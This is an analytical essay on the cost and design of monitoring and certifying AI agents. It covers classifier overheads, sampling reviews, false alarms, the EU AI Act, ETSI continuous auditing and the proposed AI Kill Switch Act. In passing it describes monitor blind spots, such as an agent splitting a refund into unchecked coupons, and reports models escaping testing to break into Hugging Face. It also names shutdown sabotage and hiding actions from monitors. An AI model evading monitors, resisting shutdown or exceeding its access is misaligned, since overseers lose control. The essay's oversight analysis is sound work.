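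Judgments by a language model cost far more. *AgentBouncer* (2026) has a model judge the risky system calls of coding agents. On average, it made 7.8 judgments per software-repair task, which raised the time from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost by 38% ($0.0036) over an unsupervised agent. A similar design called AgentSentinel made 63.7 judgments per task and raised the cost by 364%. In both cases each judgment added about 5–6% to the agent's own cost, so the obvious way to save money is to make fewer judgments.

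*Agent-Sentry* (2026) reduces the delay from auditing by using rules to decide the clear cases. Each judgment by its model takes 1.2 seconds, and a typical run contains two actions, so judging every action would add 2.4 seconds. The rules leave only 3.1% of decisions to the model, which lowers the average delay to 0.073 seconds per run. The few customers whose cases reach the model still wait 1.2 seconds or more.

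*VIGIL* adds 4.38 seconds per run on average, and this delay stays about the same however long the run is. A single model call, which translates the rules into a form software can check, takes up 92.5% of that time. The delay would hardly affect an hour-long coding job, but it would make a one-minute refund take about 7% longer.

### Classifiers on live traffic

Anthropic screens conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version of this screening system added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new version adds roughly 1% to computation on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

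Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how they reduced the compute needed for monitoring. They first had a small classifier read everything and a larger one read only what the small one flagged. The small classifier uses a third as much compute as the large one and flags about 10% of traffic, so the pair uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the large one on everything. The small classifier accounts for over three quarters of that, so they replaced it with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has already calculated while writing its answer. In their worked example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with eight billion for a small separate model. Because the probe adds almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, the total falls to about 0.055 times that of running the large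 classifier on everything, an eighth of the previous figure.

Cunningham and colleagues also list an overhead of 3.5% for the final system, measured relative to the older classifiers' overhead, not the model's compute. Since the older classifiers' overhead was 23.7%, the final system's is about 0.8% of the model's compute, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. During a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of only 0.073% for their version of the older design. Compared with that rate, the drop is about a third, and the rest of the 87% may come from different thresholds or traffic.

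OpenAI monitors for much more than one category of dangerous content. Its system runs detectors on every token and passes suspicious activity to automated investigators that use more computation. These read the agent's actions and available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the computation being monitored, though this varies widely between training and evaluation workloads. OpenAI also applies such monitoring to all tool use by customers of its Astra model, at "significant compute cost". OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems look for different things in different kinds of work, so their overheads don't show that Anthropic's approach is 20 times as efficient.

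### Records, proof and privacy

Keeping records takes little time. In a test of a financial product, *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) measured a median of 6.34 milliseconds to write an audit record to a database, though from only 20 observations. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) found that cryptographically signing an agent's action takes about 0.1 milliseconds on an ordinary eight-core computer, and checking the signature takes about 0.09 milliseconds. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's in-memory ledger took 2.6 microseconds per charge.

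A signature shows who issued a record and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the company ran the model named in the record, because the company could run a cheaper model and sign a false entry. A zero-knowledge proof can rule this out by showing mathematically that a particular model produced an output, without revealing the model's parameters. Some processors can provide another kind of evidence by signing a statement of which software they have loaded. Either kind of evidence has to cover the computation itself, so its overhead can't be estimated from the overhead of signing a short record.

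Loss of privacy is probably a bigger problem than disk space. If staff review 50 refunds a day, they read about 18,000 customers' conversations a year, some of which will mention illnesses or home addresses. Keeping less data protects privacy but makes alarms harder to investigate. OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that an alert may come without a reason, for example when OpenAI's customer has arranged for it to retain no data. The alerts don't form a complete audit history, so a company that wants one must keep its own records.

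### Sampling refunds

Suppose the retailer's staff review a random 5% of the 1,000 daily refunds, and each review takes three minutes. That is 50 refunds and 2.5 hours of work a day. If the agent's error rate jumps to 5%, the betting test described earlier needs about 73 labelled cases to raise the alarm, which take about a day and a half to collect. In that time the agent decides 1,460 requests and makes about 73 wrong payments. If staff reviewed every refund immediately, the agent would make about four wrong payments before the alarm.

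| Share reviewed | Staff time per day | Time to alarm | Wrong payments before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 minutes | 7.3 days | 365 |
| 5% | 2.5 hours | 1.5 days | 73 |
| 10% | 5 hours | 18 hours | 37 |
| 20% | 10 hours | 9 hours | 18 |
| 100% | 50 hours | 1.8 hours | 4 |

Doubling the share reviewed halves the losses before an alarm, but the retailer pays for the extra reviews every day. If an hour of review costs $30 and a wrong payment costs $50, moving from 5% to 10% costs another $75 a day, or about $27,000 a year, and saves about $1,800 each time the error rate jumps. The extra review is worthwhile only if the error rate jumps at least 15 times a year. If each wrong payment cost $5,000, one jump every six years would be enough.

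The number of labels needed to trigger an alarm doesn't depend on how many refunds the retailer handles. At 10,000 refunds a day, 50 reviews would still be enough to detect the problem in a day and a half, but the agent would make 730 wrong payments in that time. As the retailer grows, it can therefore keep its review costs fixed only if it accepts larger losses.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments showed that machine labels can replace some of this work. But in their method, giving the machine labels full weight triples the range of values that each corrected estimate can take. This loosens the bound behind the alarm unless the labels are good enough that the reduction in noise outweighs the wider range.

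### Reviewers who stop looking

These calculations assume that reviewers notice a wrong payment when they see one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and had to approve its commands. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one of these commands with an obviously dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers refused when the dangerous command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

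Anthropic sells the product. The testers weren't working on code they cared about, so professionals protecting their own systems might do better. But users approve 97% of such requests in ordinary use, which suggests the problem also occurs outside the experiment.

The retailer's sample reviewers have an easier job than people who are interrupted by requests while they work, but they could also become careless. If they missed half of the wrong payments, an error rate of 5% would look like 2.5%. At that rate the evidence in the betting test stops growing, so the alarm might never go off. The retailer can measure how often reviewers miss wrong payments by adding a few known bad refunds to the sample, at three minutes each.

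### The price of a false alarm

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, and that a slower second check of the flagged calls reduced this to 0.4%. If each remaining false alarm ended the session and errors were independent, about a third of sessions with 100 calls would end needlessly. Instead, the agent receives the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way, so a false alarm results in one retry. The software stops the agent or asks a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

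Adding the second check raised the system's miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. If the false-alarm rates carried over to refunds, the second check would cut the number of honest customers on hold from 85 a day to four and save staff about four hours, but it would let more bad refunds through.

OpenAI's monitoring for developers works after the fact, so nobody has to wait for it. However, a harmful action may already be complete when the alarm comes, and OpenAI provides no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped. A developer can therefore lose the whole task to a false alarm, and someone has to spend time comparing what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. For its own research, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern. If the alert is of the highest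 priority, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false before they are expected to pause the activity. The two periods add up to an hour, which is enough time for about 42 refunds at the retailer's pace.

### Safety gained and work lost

A monitor can also reduce harm by preventing useful work. Palumbo and colleagues tested several controls on an agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, using 97 harmless tasks and 949 runs with planted malicious instructions, and repeated the whole set five times.

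| Control | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request to the agent | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| The same, plus a model that limits the agent to relevant tools | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| The same repetition, plus rules about where each action's details came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| The same repetition, plus a ban on important actions after reading untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |

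The tool filter reduces completed work by about one percentage point for each point it takes off the attack rate. Moving from the filter to the rules reduces completed work by about five points for each point off the attack rate, and moving from the rules to the ban reduces it by nearly 100. The difference in attack rate between the rules and the ban is within the variation between repetitions. Anyone shown only the attack rates would choose the ban, although it prevents the agent from doing two thirds of its job.

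Enforcement doesn't always reduce useful work. In Palumbo and colleagues' customer-service tests, which used newer models, the monitor raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 74.7% to 81.5% for airlines and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail. The airline gain came mostly from tasks in which the monitor had blocked an action. An agent about to cancel a booking against the rules learned why it couldn't, and then handled the request properly.

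The danger of reporting safety alone is greatest when a system may decline cases. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, let three language models debate a question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system looks up how often the models were right in similar past debates and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. It acts on the answer if the result is high enough, and otherwise leaves the question to a person. The guarantee limits the probability that the system acts and is wrong, which is

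(probability of acting) × (probability of being wrong when it acts).

A system that never acts makes this product zero, so it meets any limit. The results on MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning puzzles, come close to this case.

| Test | Questions acted on | Right when it acted | Wrong actions, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% |
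| LogiQA (logic questions) | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% |
| MuSR | 9.0% | 70.3% | 2.7% |

Of these three tests, MuSR has the lowest share of wrong actions, but the system answered only 9% of the MuSR questions and got 30% of those wrong. In eight of ten random divisions of the data, it answered none. Answering every question would have produced errors in only about 34% of cases, well below the 76% limit on wrong actions for MuSR. The system answered so few because it had few past debates to learn from, which made its margin for uncertainty large. Wang and colleagues regard this as intended behaviour and report the share of questions acted on beside the accuracy. On the four larger tests, simple confidence thresholds tuned to act as often as the system did were about as accurate, so the method's benefit is that it sets the threshold beforehand from a declared limit.

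Staff have to do the work that the system declines. If the refund agent acted on only 27.9% of requests, the rate seen on LogiQA, staff would decide the other 721 a day. At three minutes each, that is 36 hours of work, so a report on the agent's safety should give both the number of refunds it settled and the number it got wrong. The same applies to Singh's mixture monitor, which prevented violations partly by halving the number of tasks the agent executed.

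### Monitoring against repeated certification

A test of 300 refunds takes 15 hours if staff have to check each answer by hand. Four tests a year take 60 hours, while reviewing 5% of each day's refunds takes about 910 hours a year. Repeated testing takes more staff time than daily sampling only if the retailer tests more often than about once every six days. The test stays the same size even if the business grows tenfold.

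However, the retailer doesn't measure the error rate between quarterly tests. If the rate jumps to 5% at a random moment, the next test is on average about 46 days away, and by then the agent makes about 2,300 wrong payments, compared with 73 under daily sampling. Quarterly testing saves about $25,000 a year in staff time at $30 an hour, but the additional wrong payments from one jump cost about $110,000 at $50 each. On these invented figures, daily sampling is cheaper if such a jump occurs more than about once every four years.

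Gomez and colleagues attribute the high cost of outside audits of advanced models to the need for scarce specialists, dedicated test equipment and secure access to the model. Such audits can also delay a release while tests are rerun. Companies that already commission outside tests have much of the required staff, equipment and access in place, which lowers the cost of the next audit. But Gomez and colleagues cite an average of one major release about every 110 days among leading developers. At that pace, a company that requires a full audit before each release may spend a good part of the year waiting.

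### When to check only consequential actions

Companies can save most of the cost of monitoring by not checking actions that can't do much harm. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic lets the agent read and search files without calling the classifier. The agent can also edit files inside the project unchecked, because the user can review and reverse those edits. The classifier checks commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Similarly, the refund agent could look up orders unchecked, while the monitor checks every payment.

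Checking only part of an agent's activity is enough only if the unchecked actions are harmless and the agent can't disguise a dangerous action as one of them. For example, many Claude Code users had written rules that approved every Python command in advance. Claude Code's auto mode suspends those rules because a Python program can do almost anything.

Individually harmless steps can also add up to harm. Reading a confidential file does no damage unless the agent then emails its contents to a stranger. Palumbo and colleagues' monitor therefore records every step but makes decisions only at the consequential ones, using the record to determine what influenced them. For the same reason, a monitor needs to keep a running total of small payments. Otherwise, the agent could issue ten unchecked coupons in place of one large refund.

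Selective checks also can't verify the retailer's 1% limit. Suppose refunds above $100 make up a tenth of requests and 60% of the money. Staff could review all of them in five hours a day and protect most of the money, but they would learn nothing about the error rate among the other 900 requests. Reviewing a random sample of 20 of those would take another hour a day. If the error rate among the 900 rose to 5%, the betting test would still take nearly four days to detect it.

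## How standards, proposals and laws combine the two models

The EU's AI Act uses parts of both models. For AI systems it classes as high-risk, it requires an assessment before sale, another after certain changes, monitoring after sale, and a way for people to stop the system. These requirements probably don't apply to the refund agent, because deciding refunds isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list does include screening job applicants, so suppose the retailer also buys an AI tool that ranks applicants for its warehouse jobs.

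### The EU's sequence for high-risk systems

The tool's developer has to manage risks (Article 9), write technical documentation (Article 11) and run a quality management system (Article 17). Article 43 requires a conformity assessment, which checks the tool against the Act's requirements. The developer of a hiring tool carries out this assessment itself. Outside bodies mainly assess biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Finally, the developer signs a declaration of conformity (Article 47). This isn't a certification as ISO/IEC 17000 defines it, because no third party makes the statement.

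The developer must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that wasn't planned for in the first assessment and that either affects the tool's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the tool keeps learning after sale, changes that the developer described in advance don't count. A developer can therefore retrain the tool every month without a new assessment if the original documents cover the retraining and its effects.

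Drift in the applicants isn't a modification of the tool, so it doesn't trigger a new assessment, and monitoring has to catch it. Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime. If the developer has reason to think the tool no longer complies, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool. The retailer must also monitor the tool and suspend its use if it may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights (Article 26).

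Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system, such as a hiring tool, be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The Act leaves the decision to a person and doesn't require an automatic halt or set a numerical limit on errors. A recruiter who reads one application at a time is unlikely to notice that the tool ranks women lower on average, so the button is of little use unless someone also compares rankings across applications.

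None of these duties applies yet. Amendments in 2026 moved the starting date for listed uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

### A standard for continuous auditing

*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026), a technical specification from the European standards body ETSI, describes a method for meeting these duties. ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act doesn't mandate continuous auditing, but expects future standards under the Act to require it.

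A company that uses the method first lists the requirements its system must meet, from laws to internal policies. For each requirement, it identifies the risks, chooses a metric and a limit, and decides how and how often software will take the measurement. This plan serves as the settings file for the assessment software. The software collects logs and other records, compares the measurements with the limits, and updates the system's conformity status. Assessments run on a schedule, whenever a new model goes live, and after events such as a large drift in the data.

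ETSI illustrates the method with two invented companies. The first makes an assistant that summarises customers' support requests and drafts replies. The risk is that names, email addresses or phone numbers end up in its summaries or logs. Every week, and after each new release, software scans the logs and a sample of outputs for personal data. The company allows leaks in at most 0.5% of them, because the scanner gives too many false positives for a zero limit to be practical. In one month the scanner finds leaks in 0.3%, and the report lists the status as "conformant".

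The example doesn't give a sample size, so it's unclear how much this result proves. Three leaks in 1,000 outputs would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of almost 0.8%. The company would need about 3,700 outputs with 11 leaks before it could claim a rate below 0.5%. The scanner can also miss leaks. If it finds only half, the true rate is 0.6% and the assistant has failed. The specification requires companies to identify such sources of uncertainty but only recommends quantifying them, and the example compares the raw measurement with the limit.

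The second company forecasts demand for an online shop. Its main risk is that customers' behaviour drifts away from its model's training data. It measures drift with the population stability index, which compares the share of cases in each category now with the share in the training data. For each category, software multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then adds up the results. Two identical distributions score zero. By a common rule of thumb, a score above 0.25 means major drift, and the company sets its limit at 0.20.

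One week in August the score reaches 0.27, after three consecutive days above the limit. The status becomes "non-conformant (temporary)", and the company has about a week to retrain the model on recent data and adjust how it processes its inputs. The model keeps producing forecasts during that time, so continuous auditing needn't include a halt. That seems reasonable here, since the shop would probably rather have a poor forecast than none, but it would be much too weak a response for a system that could injure someone in the meantime.

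A drift score doesn't measure harm, either. In the courier strike described earlier, lost parcels rose from 5% to 20% of refund requests. The index for that change is 0.15 × ln(0.20/0.05) + (−0.15) × ln(0.80/0.95), or about 0.23, which is above a limit of 0.20. But the refund agent reaches its 1% error limit when lost parcels make up only about 14% of requests and the index is just 0.10. The drift alarm wouldn't sound until the share reached about 19%, when the agent's error rate would be nearly 1.3%. A harmless change, such as the shoe sale mentioned earlier, could also push the index past 0.20.

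ETSI also describes a "living certificate", for which a certification body's software receives the company's evidence continuously and can renew or revoke the certificate automatically. The company is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for applying its decision rules correctly. Revocation withdraws a statement on which customers, insurers and regulators may rely. It stops the system only if a contract or law requires that, or if the company's own software halts the system when the certificate is revoked.

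The method can also link certificates along a supply chain. The retailer's software could query the conformity status of the language model behind its refund agent and include it in its own assessment. This would help when suppliers replace or withdraw models at short notice, if they agreed to publish the models' status in machine-readable form.

### Certificates that lose their validity automatically

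Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Each certificate would list the conditions under which it is valid and define which changes are large enough to matter. After such a change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it. Companies would tell auditors about changes in advance, and a public register could show each company's auditor and latest conclusions.

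Reviews would be more frequent for claims about things that change quickly. Each claim could also lapse separately. For example, a change to the refund agent's prompt would cast doubt on the agent's tested error rate but would not affect a finding about staff training.

Certification in other fields already carries continuing obligations. An aviation company must apply to amend its approval when its activities no longer fit it, and organisations with an information-security certificate must maintain their controls and correct weaknesses. But AI systems change much more often than most regulated products, and Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review. Customers would soon ignore downgrades if every prompt edit caused one, but if only a new model did, a long series of small edits could produce a very different system under a valid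 certificate.

In Srivastava's R-BED method, every piece of evidence comes with a list of the components it depends on and a rating of how critical each one is. The effect of changing a component depends on its rating and the size of the change.

| Importance of the component to the evidence | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
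| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

In Srivastava's example, a major model change invalidates the evidence that oversized refunds can't go through. Staff must also repeat the test for leaks of other customers' data and review the results of one monitoring drill. The record of how fast the monitor detects problems stays valid because it doesn't depend on the model. A patch to the prompt doesn't affect any of the evidence, and neither would 50 patches in a row, because the table covers each change separately. Srivastava acknowledges this gap and suggests that companies limit accumulated changes.

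R-BED also makes permission to operate depend on evidence. A named person authorises the system for up to 90 days for the riskiest uses and up to a year for the least risky, and the permission can't outlast the evidence behind it. When evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported returns to "unresolved", and the system may not operate freely while a claim about serious harm is unresolved. Depending on the evidence, the authority can deploy, restrict or stop the system, order repairs, or pass the decision upwards. By default, the system is stopped pending review if serious harm occurs or if the only safeguard against such harm fails.

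The standard of proof is stricter than in ETSI's example. Someone must set the limit before the test, and the claim counts as supported only if the upper end of the confidence interval is within that limit. Three leaks in 1,000 outputs would leave the 0.5% claim unresolved. This rule is better for a certificate, although it makes small companies pay for large samples.

Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether R-BED improves decisions. The cost of keeping its records up to date is also unknown, and the method depends on a complete list of components. If the retailer forgets to record that a test relied on a particular data source, a change to that source won't invalidate the test.

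### Certifying a continuous defence

R-BED's register responds to changes in the system and to scheduled dates. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) examines certificates that become false even though the product hasn't changed. It focuses on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital components, most of which applies from 11 December 2027. Like the AI Act, it requires an assessment before sale and another after a substantial modification. A security camera can pass the assessment before sale because nobody knows of an exploitable flaw in its software. If an AI agent finds one the following week, the camera is open to attack, but nothing has triggered a new assessment.

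The time available for repairs has also shrunk. In data on 3,549 published flaws and the code that exploited them, the median time to an exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. Certification based on regular updates depends on the manufacturer having time to issue them. The trend began before AI agents could write exploits, so they aren't its only cause, but they will probably keep the interval short.

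Mayoral-Vilches proposes certifying that a product is enrolled in a continuous defence. An AI agent would repeatedly attack the product with current methods, look for new weaknesses and help repair them, under human supervision. Regulators would keep an up-to-date description of what attackers can do, and a major advance in attack methods would reopen assessments even if the manufacturer had changed nothing.

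For the refund agent, this could mean software that tries new fraud stories on a copy of the agent every night, with a deadline for fixing any weaknesses they expose. A certificate of enrolment would show customers that this testing happens, but not that the agent wrongly pays at most 1% of refunds. A retailer with a weak attacking program could qualify unless the certificate also set a minimum standard for the attacks.

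Mayoral-Vilches reports that, in tests, an attacking AI agent achieved 79% of its objectives against an undefended humanoid robot and 75% against an undefended robotic lawn mower. With the defence, it achieved 14% and 8%, and never gained control of functions that affect safety. These are large reductions, but the defence combined an AI agent with ordinary measures such as a firewall, and the tests compared it with no defence, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the defending agent. Mayoral-Vilches also works for Alias Robotics, which develops defences of this kind.

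The paper's other evidence is less favourable to the defenders. In 23 contests between AI agents, the defending agents patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities, while the attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. When the defenders also had to keep the service running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer significant. Mayoral-Vilches adds that a defending agent is itself a target. The retailer would be giving another AI system deep access to its software, and would need some assurance about that system too.

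R-BED and this proposal cover different risks, so a company could combine them. The register shows which evidence to replace after the company changes its system, and the continuous attacks reveal when the outside world has changed. R-BED, unlike this proposal, assigns someone to decide whether the system may keep operating.

### Laws that would let a government order a stop

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within days, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to do so (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce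 Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

The bill would cover few companies. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it would apply to companies that operate an AI system as a service for outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. These companies would have to maintain the ability to refuse new requests, cut off users, reduce the system's computing power, disable single capabilities and shut the whole system down.

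The secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. One kind of incident is unintended AI conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Other kinds require no harm, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring systems or gaining unauthorised access to its own parameters. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, so the secretary might begin by having one capability disabled.

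The company would carry out the order itself, as soon as practicable, and preserve the model and its records. Officials could then check compliance through audits and inspections. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports maximum fines of $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating an emergency order.

This is an emergency shutdown ordered by people, and it would be slower than an automatic halt because three senior officials have to confer first. It could still help against a system that causes damage over several days, but an attack that lasts an hour would probably end before they acted. The limits on deaths and damage, like a circuit breaker, take effect only after the loss. The triggers that don't require harm could take effect earlier, but they depend on detecting that a system is hiding its actions, which in most cases the developer's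 own monitor would have to do. The bill would also make developers report serious failures, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*.

A shutdown order for a major model would affect every business that uses it. If the refund agent ran on that model, the retailer would lose it when thousands of other companies lost theirs. To address this, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) includes switching to a backup or an earlier version among the possible measures. It also mentions the risk of a measure disrupting critical infrastructure. It gives the government 180 days after enactment to publish standards for shutting systems down, but these would be voluntary.

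The table compares this bill with the other ways of stopping a system or withdrawing its certificate.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Who decides | What must be in place beforehand | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The overseer's judgment | The person overseeing the system | A stop button or similar procedure | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| ETSI's living certificate (withdraws the certificate only) | Evidence that the system no longer conforms | The certification body, possibly through software | Agreed metrics and limits, and a secure data connection | Published in January 2026 |
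| R-BED | Serious harm, or failure of the only barrier against it | A named authority | Evidence that the safeguards work, with an expiry date | Untested proposal |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The ability to restrict the system and shut it down | Introduced in July 2026 |

The bill had not passed by early August, when Lieu said in an interview that Congress needed to pass it this year (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Other shutdown proposals of 2026 include the AI Emergency Button Act in the US and recommendations by experts in California. The UK government rejected a similar amendment.

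Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to use such a law quickly enough against an intrusion, and more likely to use it wrongly. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. The first objection is strong for fast attacks. The second is weaker here because the bill mainly requires a working switch, so companies can still compete on other aspects of safety.

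Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers' proposals leave it dangerously unclear who triggers a kill switch, what it shuts off and when its use is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act names the official and lists the possible measures, but it is less clear about when they are justified. One of its triggers is a system that pursues a goal its developer never intended. This could describe a model that copies itself to another company's computers, but also a refund agent that tries to please customers instead of applying the policy. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown of the refund agent, but it leaves much to the secretary's judgment.

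### Audit before release, or assurance throughout

These arrangements reflect a wider dispute about whether governments should require companies to pass an audit before releasing a powerful AI system. The US took a small step in this direction in June 2026 with an executive order that, according to Eastern Eye, allows the government to assess the national security risks of the most advanced systems before release.

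The best reason to require an audit before launch is that monitoring would detect some harms too late. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the first recorded failure may be the catastrophe. Once a company has published a model's parameters for anyone to download, it also can't shut down the copies, and the AI Kill Switch Act would cover only systems that a company operates as a service. A company also has the strongest motive to fix a problem while it still needs approval to launch.

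Opponents reply that approval goes out of date quickly and that audits take too long. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at the level of today's best practice costs $300,000 to $600,000 and takes between several weeks and a few months. The level they recommend for the leading developers might cost $1 million or more and take several months. At $1 million per audit and the pace mentioned earlier, one major release every 110 days, a developer would pay a little over $3 million a year. That is less than 1% of the $500 million in revenue at which the AI Kill Switch Act would begin to apply, so for companies of that size with such frequent releases, time is a bigger obstacle than money. For a small company, the cost alone could rule out a release.

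An audit at the time of release may also come too late. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, before the company had released all of them. A licence that applied only to products on sale would not have covered those tests, but the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose could have, because they would examine how a company uses its models internally.

The alternative is to let companies release systems without prior approval and require continuous assurance instead. This approach bases the evidence on the system in use, detects drift and new attacks, and gives no official the power to hold back a useful product. Mayoral-Vilches makes the strongest version of this argument, that a one-time certificate can be worse than none because buyers trust it after it stops being true.

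However, under assurance without a licence, a system that fails its assessment is already in use, as ETSI's second example illustrates. Its "non-conformant (temporary)" status may last as long as the company keeps writing repair plans. An auditor can reject a system before release with little disruption to existing customers, whereas a regulator who withdraws a popular system takes it away from people who rely on it. Continuous assurance also detects only what someone has chosen to measure.

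The case for a mandatory audit therefore seems strongest where one failure could be catastrophic or where nobody can recall the system. For most other systems, including the refund agent, continuous assurance should do more good for the money, provided the consequences of a failed assessment are fixed in advance. For example, a failure could lower the payment ceiling after a week and stop the system after a month. Even for the most dangerous systems, approval would need to expire, with monitoring until then, as it does under R-BED.

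### Who certifies the monitor

Whichever side prevails, a law that relies on monitoring depends on the monitor working correctly. The monitor therefore needs its own audit, which has to cover its data, limit, alarm and stopping mechanism.

| Part | What an independent party can check | When the result lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Every way of compensating a customer reaches the monitor | The agent gets a new tool or payment route |
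| Limit | The figure suits the use, and the retailer fixed it before seeing results | The use or the cost of an error changes |
| Alarm | Recorded refunds, with and without added errors, produce the promised false-alarm probability and detection delay | The mix of requests or the labelling method changes |
| Stop | Payments cease in a drill, and the agent can't reach the switch | Someone changes the payment server or access rights |

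ETSI requires a company to justify each limit by the system's intended use and risk. If a testing tool contains AI, the company must also include the tool's errors in its account of uncertainty. But the company being audited normally chooses the metrics, sets the limits and runs the measurements. An outside auditor verifies or accepts these choices "where applicable". In a self-assessment there is no outside auditor, so the company also gives the verdict.

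Srivastava grades safeguards, including monitors, by how much is known about them. At the first level, the safeguard merely exists. At the second, someone has reviewed its design, and at the third, tests have shown that it meets limits set beforehand. It reaches the top level only when an independent party has verified those tests. A monitor tested only by the retailer's own developers can't rise above the third level, however well it performs.

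Such tests need a fair number of trials. In Srivastava's example, all ten monitoring drills lead to an intervention in time, which shows only that at least 69% of such drills would succeed. To claim a 95% success rate at the usual confidence level, the retailer would need 59 successes in a row. It could test the alarm that many times by replaying old refunds with different sets of added errors, which would not disturb customers. It would be less willing to cut off live payments 59 times, so for the stop it will have to rely on an inspection of the payment server's code and a few realistic drills.

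The independent party could be an accredited certification body, a specialist testing firm or a separate department of the same company. Srivastava accepts a department with its own reporting line as independent, but Brundage and colleagues don't consider this enough to convince outsiders. They want lead auditors to own no shares in the company they audit, and audit firms to keep assurance separate from consulting and avoid depending on one client. In other industries, a firm's independence is in doubt if one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. AI auditors would find that limit hard to meet because there are so few large developers. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors' pay not to depend on the result, and would prefer that the audited company not pay auditors directly.

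A firm that sells monitors shouldn't certify its own, for the same reason that Zeltser objected to one company writing, testing and insuring under AIUC-1. The monitor and the certifier should also be technically independent, because if they use the same language model to judge refunds, they are likely to miss the same bad ones.

Someone then has to check the certifiers. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The new body would set standards, inspect a selection of audits and withdraw accreditation from poor auditors. Each level has much less to examine than the one below, so the chain of inspectors needn't be endless. The monitor checks every refund, the auditor checks the monitor once or twice a year and after important changes, and the oversight body checks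 a few audits.

With a living certificate, the list also includes the software that decides whether to revoke it. The certification body can test that software much as the retailer tests its halt, by submitting evidence that should fail and checking whether the certificate is revoked.
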